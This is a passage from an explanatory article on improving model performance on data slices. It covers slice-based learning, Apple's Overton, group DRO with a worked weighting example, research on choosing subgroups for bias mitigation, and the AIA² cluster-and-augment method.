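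Most of the benefit of slice-based learning came from one kind of request with over 10,000 examples, where the score rose by almost two points. The score didn't change on the five rarest kinds, although the method was supposed to help with rare requests. The researchers also warn that the model would become much more complex with 200 slices, because each slice needs its own membership head and representation.

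The original formula adds each slice's prediction score to its membership score. This works when there are two possible answers and each slice has one prediction score, but with 64 possible answers, each slice has 64 prediction scores and there is no obvious way to add them. *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), by many of the same researchers, leaves the prediction scores out in such cases. It also adds a second set of weights, based on comparing each example with a learned prototype of each slice.

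They also ran the original method on CoLA with a much weaker base model, whose overall Matthews correlation was 0.24. Average F1 on two slices, long sentences and questions, rose by 9 points, but the Matthews correlation on them rose by only 2. F1 can rise simply because a model calls more sentences grammatical, which doesn't by itself raise the Matthews correlation. Both overall scores fell by 0.01. The best of their six new versions raised the correlation on the two slices by 8 points, but picking the best of six probably exaggerates its advantage.

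In Apple's Overton system, an engineer marks some examples as a slice. The system then reports accuracy on the slice and gives the model extra capacity for it. Ré and colleagues report that one product gained over 50 points of F1 on a slice of rare, highly ambiguous queries without any change to the training data. They don't give the starting score or the number of queries, and the result comes from the company that built the system.

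Overton also cut the errors of four products by 40% to 82% compared with the systems it replaced. *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (2021) repeats this result. Slicing could account for a large or a small part of the improvement, because Overton also trains one model on several tasks at once and relies on weak supervision for 80% to 99% of its training labels.

### Training for the worst group

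A developer can also leave the model's architecture alone and change what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a 5% slice has a weight of 0.05. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise, over models, the largest of (average loss in group 1, average loss in group 2, …)

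The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Suppose flagged comments have a loss of 0.60 and unflagged comments a loss of 0.15, and both groups start with a weight of 0.50. The program multiplies each weight by e to the power of the group's loss times a step size, here 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weights become 0.61 for flagged comments and 0.39 for unflagged ones, so the flagged comments count for more in the next update.

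*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Group DRO requires a group label for every training and validation example, and that a low training loss on a small group doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new examples from that group. Slicing functions can supply the missing labels with little effort, so it is important to know how much their mistakes affect the trained model.

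In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested group DRO and three other methods with many different groupings. One of their four datasets consists of chest X-rays, in which the model is trained to detect fluid around the lungs. They selected the training images so that a pacemaker was a good clue to the disease, correct for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. The clue was useless in the test images, so a model that relied on pacemakers would do badly on them. During development, that model would appear to do worse on one sex.

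A developer who saw that gap would probably group the training data by sex. In the experiments, grouping by the attribute corresponding to sex lowered performance in 10 of 16 cases. Grouping by both the misleading clue and the correct answer worked much better. The table averages results over group DRO and a method that samples all groups equally often.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-served group | Accuracy gap |
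|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Attribute with the visible gap (such as sex) | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Random | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Misleading clue and correct answer | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| The same, with half the group labels wrong | 0.741 | 0.056 |
| All three properties | 0.792 | 0.020 |

The last two columns always compare the groups with the visible gap, such as men and women, whichever groups the training used. The pattern arises because the pacemaker is a correct clue at least 80% of the time, however much weight the training program gives to men or women. Weighting by pacemaker and disease can remove the link between the two.

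Even a perfectly measured slice gap doesn't show that the slice is the right group to train on. If the toxicity classifier fails on comments about Muslims because it treats the word "muslim" as a sign of toxicity, the developer should separate toxic from harmless comments within the slice, because giving more weight to the whole slice could leave the link between the word and the label in place.

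Noisy labels did less harm than using the wrong groups. When Alloula and colleagues mislabelled more than 10% of the examples, reweighting helped less, but the models still did better than with ordinary training. The other two methods, which change the model instead of the example weights, often did worse than ordinary training at every noise level. One of them is the method in the study most similar to slice-based learning, because it has a separate prediction head for each group.

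These mislabelled examples were random, however, whereas a slicing function's mistakes can be related to the classifier's. For example, the pattern that catches the easy members of the religion slice flags 600 comments out of 10,000. If the training data have the same proportions, and the program gives flagged and unflagged comments equal total weight, each flagged comment would count 8.3 times as much as in ordinary training and each unflagged comment 0.53 times as much. The 200 members that the pattern misses are the hardest in the slice, with a classifier accuracy of only 0.475, and they would count about half as much as in ordinary training, even though the method is meant to help the slice.

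### Finding groups during training

*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) finds groups by clustering instead of starting with given ones. Its program clusters the training texts by a combination of their content and the current model's predictions, then compares the mix of labels in each cluster with the mix in the whole dataset. If a label is too rare in a cluster, the program picks the examples with that label on which the model does worst and has a language model write new ones like them. After another round of training, it clusters the data again.

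Rao and colleagues tested AIA² on five datasets with recorded groups, using the groups only for scoring. The table gives the worst-group score, which is accuracy for the first three datasets and F1 for the other two. Unlike AIA², Group DRO had access to the recorded groups.

| Dataset and groups | Group DRO | Best earlier method | AIA² | AIA² with random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumAID, by disaster | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
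| WWW2015, by company | 76.7 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| HateXplain, by target of the post | 54.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| RE3D, by source | 60.0 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| CrossNER, by subject | 61.9 | 62.5 | 63.8 | 61.1 |

AIA² beat the best earlier method on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The scores varied between training runs with standard deviations of about 0.8 to 1.9, so no single gain is convincing, but the consistency across datasets is encouraging. The last column shows the results with random clusters, a control that Chen's team lacked. This version did worse than the full method on all five datasets and worse than the best earlier method on four, so the method's own clusters seem to contribute something beyond extra data.

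The clusters didn't have to match the recorded groups. On RE3D the match was poor, and AIA² still came out slightly ahead. This fits the finding by Alloula's team that groups with a visible gap may not be the best for training.

The method can introduce noise of its own, because a language model writes the new examples and may give them the wrong label. For classification, the program favors texts that get a similar prediction to the original example. But the originals were chosen because the model did badly on them, so a similar prediction is often wrong. The similarity shows that the new text is as hard for the model as the original, but not that its label is correct. The method also needs more time and memory than group DRO. On WWW2015, training took 45 minutes and 72 gigabytes of memory, compared with 21 minutes and 17 gigabytes for group DRO.

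### Whether slice-based learning is still used

Slice-based learning in its original form now seems to be rare. The open-source library still includes a class for it, `SliceAwareClassifier`, but it supports only tasks with two possible answers. Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of the same research, doesn't let users of its commercial product train a model directly on slices. Neither Alloula's team nor Rao's included slice-based learning among the methods they compared. Apple and Amazon may still run versions of it, but their published accounts date from 2019 and 2021.

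Slices are still common in testing. *CASPER* (2026), for example, ranks them so that retesting systems built on language models after a change takes fewer resources.
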